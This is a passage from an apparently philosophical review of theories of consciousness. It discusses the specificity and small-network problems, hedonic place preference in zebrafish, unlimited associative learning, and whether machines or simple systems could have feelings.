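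Formal methods do not remove this difficulty. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that calculates the probability that a system is conscious from evidence about the system and a person's confidence in different theories. They checked the model on a human and a thermostat, and the results were sensible for both. A useful model must pass this check, but many incompatible models would also pass it.

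### How finely to state a theory

Researchers develop most theories of consciousness by studying people, and no other animal or machine has exactly the organisation of a human brain. To apply a theory beyond humans, they have to decide which details of the human case matter. Shevlin (2021) calls this the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*.

SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) uses global workspace theory to illustrate the problem. The theory holds that people are conscious of information that the brain makes widely available to its other systems. Our workspace serves planning, self-awareness and memory for past events. If a workspace doesn't have to serve these functions, a laptop's clock might qualify, because it makes the time available to every program.

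Solms's restriction raises the same question. All three of the conditions below are true of people, and the human evidence supports them equally well.

| Feeling requires | Fish | Octopus | Controller with two needs and two vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A periaqueductal grey that ranks needs | Meets it | Does not | Does not |
| Neurons that rank needs | Meets it | Meets it | Does not |
| Any mechanism that ranks needs | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |

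A strict statement risks what Block called chauvinism, and a loose one risks liberalism. A theorist could instead say that a system is conscious to the degree that it resembles us, but would then have to say which resemblances count. Shevlin prefers to start from abilities that seem to go with consciousness in people, look for them in other creatures, and use this evidence and the theories to correct each other. This approach is sensible for animals, which share much of our biology. It helps less with machines, since engineers can build one of these abilities without the others.

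### Very small networks

*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) requires a theory to specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Its "other-systems argument" challenges theories that cannot do this. One example is a theory that links consciousness to loops of activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Damage to part of the thalamus can cause coma, but this does not show whether an animal without a thalamus is conscious. To find out, researchers would need to know what the thalamus does that matters for consciousness, and whether anything else could do it.

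A theory that gives a precise answer to this question faces the opposite problem. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that, for each model they consider, someone could build a tiny network that meets the model's conditions but that hardly anyone would call conscious. If signals that travel in loops are sufficient for consciousness, two neurons connected to each other are conscious. Even a thermostat can be described as a network, with one neuron that senses the temperature and another that switches the heater on and off.

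Requiring more neurons does not solve the problem. There is no obvious reason to expect more consciousness in a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, than in a line of three. Requiring complexity is more promising, but Herzog and colleagues show that nine neurons in three loosely connected groups can score highly on one well-known measure of complexity.

Doerig and colleagues suspect that many theories avoid one argument only by becoming vulnerable to the other. If predictive processing means a simple way of computing errors, for example, a small network can do it. If it means whatever the human brain does, it gives no guidance about other systems. They think Damasio's 2010 account of the self is too loosely defined to identify which other systems are conscious. His maps have the same problem. Solms's condition is more exact, but the box with two vents is in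 effect a small network that meets it.

Deane responds to the other-systems argument by proposing that researchers look at how other animals filter out the sensations their own actions cause. Animals with detailed models of themselves should have elaborate ways of doing this. Researchers could test for such filtering, but its simplest form is easy to engineer. For example, a robot can subtract the noise of its own motors from its microphone's input.

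A theorist could also accept that tiny networks are conscious. Doerig and colleagues reply that no data would then constrain the theory, because nobody can compare conscious and unconscious states in a small network. The theorist would also have to explain why a human brain, which contains billions of small networks, seems to have a single consciousness.

Like premise 3 of the overgeneration objection, the small-network argument relies on intuition, so it too only shifts the burden of proof to the theorist.

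### Hedonic place preference

Researchers often look for a marker of feeling in animals, which is behaviour that indicates feeling without settling what feeling is. One candidate comes from drug experiments. An animal can move freely between two compartments that look different. Researchers record which one it avoids, repeatedly give it a drug there, and then see whether it spends more time there when the drug is absent.

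Animals evolved to return to places where they have found food, but fish did not evolve to seek cocaine or morphine, which do not nourish them. Solms and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary place preference from hedonic place preference, in which the reward has no survival value. The natural explanation for hedonic place preference is that the animal likes or wants how the drug makes it feel.

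Zebrafish pass this test. In *Behavioral and Molecular Analysis of Nicotine-Conditioned Place Preference in Zebrafish*, Kedikian, Faillace and Bernabeu (2013) gave the fish nicotine in a compartment they had at first avoided, and the fish then spent more time there. A control group that was also exposed to nicotine, but in a counterbalanced arrangement, showed no significant shift, which counts against the explanation that nicotine had only made the compartment less unpleasant. In *Mitragynine Attenuates Withdrawal Syndrome in Morphine-Withdrawn Zebrafish*, fish also came to prefer a compartment they had not preferred before when they were given morphine there at 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre of water, though the preference was weaker at 3 milligrams.

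In 2024, researchers at a conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness took a straw poll on which single test provides the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. Hedonic place preference received the most votes. The 27 invited participants included Solms, Shevlin, Merker and Jablonka. Solms and colleagues stress that the poll was informal and does not show that the test is the best one.

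They expect their own software agent to pass the test if a place gives off signals that used to mean food but no longer do. The agent would keep going back, at least until its real hunger became too strong to overlook.

A much simpler program would pass too. Suppose it keeps a number for each compartment, starting at 0, and moves that number halfway towards 1 after each visit in which a sensor detects a reward. If the program always goes to the compartment with the higher number, it will return to the rewarded compartment after the reward is gone. The program has no body or needs and regulates nothing, so passing the test is not even evidence of homeostasis.

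Solms and colleagues make a similar point with a "zombie", an agent that feels nothing but has a faulty sensor that registers cocaine as food. It would pass the test and then run out of fuel. They conclude that passing is not enough, because the mechanism behind the behaviour matters. This is fair, but it means the test cannot support their theory, because someone would already need to know which mechanisms produce feeling to judge whether their agent's does.

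The result means more for fish because they also share relevant brain circuits with us. Solms and colleagues note that all vertebrates have separate circuits for eating from hunger and eating for taste, and that people associate eating for taste with pleasure. Still, a preference does not prove pleasure even in people. People with an addiction, for example, often keep wanting and taking a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

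### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker is more demanding. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) defines it as associative learning that has five features.

| Feature | What the animal can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a whole pattern | A black-and-yellow thing that buzzes and has a certain smell will sting |
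| Novel stimuli | Learn about something that had no meaning for it before | An artificial pattern comes to signal food |
| Second-order conditioning | Build one association on another | A bell signals food, and then a light signals the bell |
| Trace conditioning | Connect events separated by a gap | A tone stops, and a puff of air follows a second later |
| Revaluation | Quickly change what something is worth | A food that made the animal ill no longer attracts it |

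Birch and colleagues model their argument on research into the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on what life is, but they largely agree on a list of abilities that are together sufficient for it, such as metabolism and growth. Some have proposed that open-ended heredity could first arise only in systems with all of these abilities, so life had begun by the time it appeared. Birch and colleagues compile a similar list of eight abilities for consciousness, including combining information from different senses, paying attention selectively, evaluating things as good or bad, and telling oneself apart from the world. They argue that an animal needs all eight for open-ended learning.

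Which animals qualify is still partly a guess. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown several of the features, but in separate experiments. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new visual patterns and can build one association on another with smells, but the two abilities might rely on different mechanisms. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have all the features. They tentatively exclude sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms. Birch (*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, 2019) reports that they infer from this distribution that consciousness evolved at least three times.

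Bacteria and plants do not meet the criterion on present evidence. But Birch and colleagues intend the marker only as positive evidence, and in *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka declined critics' invitation to add a negative marker. The positive marker therefore cannot support premise 3 for any organism.

Testing for open-ended learning also does not favour one restriction over another. An octopus maps its body, ranks its needs, makes predictions, and would decay without its metabolism. If open-ended learning shows that an octopus feels, that result fits every restriction based on one of those features.

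The marker leads to predictions that researchers can test in people. In masking, an image shown immediately after another can prevent a person from consciously seeing the first, though the first may still affect their behaviour. Birch and colleagues predict that people will never learn about a masked image in the five ways above, though they might learn simpler associations, such as one between events that overlap in time. They make the same prediction for blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. If someone learned an association across a time gap with an image they did not consciously see, this would count against the marker.

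Researchers could then try masking on animals. If a bee lost its open-ended learning but kept the simpler kind under the same conditions as people, that would be better evidence than the learning alone, because this pattern separates conscious from unconscious perception in us. The evidence would still only concern perception, and a bee might see consciously without any state feeling good or bad to it.

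Learning machines can in principle have all five features. A program can recognise new patterns with a neural network, keep a record of recent events, pass value back from one signal to an earlier one, and recalculate its plans when a reward changes. Birch and colleagues reply that machines are not a counterexample, because people designed them. A computer virus copies itself, but it could not have existed before living programmers did, so it does not undermine heredity as a sign of when life began. Similarly, a machine that learns without limit can do so because conscious people designed it.

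This reply defends using the marker to date the origin of consciousness, but whether a machine feels now does not obviously depend on who built it. Birch and colleagues also claim only that their eight abilities are sufficient for consciousness in living organisms. Their account therefore does not settle whether a machine is conscious, with or without open-ended learning.

### Felt and unfelt regulation in one person

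Doerig and colleagues argue that a theory of consciousness should explain conscious experiences that have an unconscious counterpart, as in masking, where a stimulus can be processed without being consciously seen. Otherwise researchers may be studying something that merely accompanies consciousness. Doerig and colleagues list homeostatic bodily responses among the processes that theorists have linked to consciousness without meeting this standard. Homeostatic theorists could meet it by comparing automatic breathing with air hunger in the same person.

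With visual masking, researchers can set the delay between two images so that people see the first one on about half of the trials. The images are the same every time, so they cannot explain differences in the brain between seen and unseen trials. An experiment on breathing could use the same method. Researchers would find a level of carbon dioxide at which a volunteer on a ventilator reports air hunger about half the time, hold it there, and compare the moments when the volunteer feels air hunger with the moments when they don't.

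They could also vary the factors that the restrictions emphasise. Suppose the volunteer has two buttons, one of which delivers a few deeper breaths. In one session the same button always works, and in another the working button changes without warning. The researchers keep carbon dioxide constant and make sure the volunteer gets the same number of deep breaths in both sessions, since expanding the lungs reduces air hunger. If uncertainty about how to meet a need makes the need felt, as Solms holds, air hunger should be stronger or more frequent when the working button changes. If only the strength of the bodily signal matters, ratings of air hunger should be the same in both sessions. The researchers would need separate ratings of anxiety, because uncertainty might make people anxious without making them short of breath.

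A series of such experiments could show which factor makes the difference in people. If volunteers with a completely reliable button felt just as much air hunger, uncertainty about what to do would not be necessary for it, and Solms would have to change his condition. At present, most of the restrictions face no test that could force such a change.

Extending the result to other creatures is harder. A factor that feeling requires in people may not be necessary in other creatures, just as birds need feathers to fly but bats do not. It may not be sufficient either. Uncertainty might make a need felt only in a brain that already meets other conditions, which the experiment would not reveal because every volunteer meets them.

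The inference that an animal feels something is strongest for the animals most like us. If a rat's brain changed in the same way as a person's does when air hunger begins, and the rat then started looking for air, we could reasonably conclude that it felt something similar. A bacterium or a robot has too little in common with us for the same reasoning to work.

### A gradual or a sharp line

All this assumes there is a line to find. Many biologists think feeling probably emerged gradually over evolutionary time. Birch and colleagues think the boundary is vague, as it is for life. A bacterium is alive and a molecule of sugar is not, but some simple self-producing chemical systems would be hard to classify. None of the proposed restrictions has an obvious threshold either, because maps become more detailed, needs more numerous and plans longer by small steps.

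Philosophers who expect a sharp line reply that a system either has some feeling, however faint, or has none. Chalmers, for example, doubts that consciousness has borderline cases. A slight ache is still a feeling, just as a dim lamp is still on.

This reply correctly separates the question of whether experience comes in degrees from the question of whether it can be indeterminate that a person has any experience. Doerig and colleagues note that people seem to pass through a continuum from deep anaesthesia through drowsiness to full alertness, though they consider it unclear how far this impression is correct. Even if it is correct, it may show only that experience becomes richer or more intense by degrees once there is some. It does not show that the presence of experience is ever indeterminate.

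Feeling could have begun abruptly even though brains evolved gradually, because small steps in an underlying property can produce an abrupt change, as when water cools smoothly and then freezes at a particular temperature. But our difficulty in imagining a borderline feeling is weak evidence that none exist. We can only imagine or remember states that we clearly experienced, and a borderline state might leave nothing definite to remember.

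If feeling comes in degrees, a homeostatic theorist could call a worm or a bacterium a borderline case, which would soften the overgeneration objection for some organisms but not answer it. The theorist would still need to say what feeling varies with, and the candidates rank systems differently. The simulated agent ranks above the self-maintaining robot with separate control loops if feeling depends on weighing one need against another, but below it if feeling depends on having a body to maintain. If feeling varied with the amount of regulation, the thermostat would have a little feeling unless the theorist added a threshold below which there is none, and that threshold would again be a dividing line.

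Some philosophers hold that consciousness is identical with a physical property, although nobody could have deduced this from the physics, and Solms's comparison with lightning and thunder suggests a similar view. Birch argues that on such a view the word "conscious" does not refer to a single property. We apply it to ourselves, and in us several properties always occur together, such as ranking needs and ranking them with neurons. Our use of the word does not determine which of these we mean. If a system has some of these properties but not others, as is the case for many animals and the box with two vents, there would be no fact about whether it is conscious, and so no experiment could discover one.
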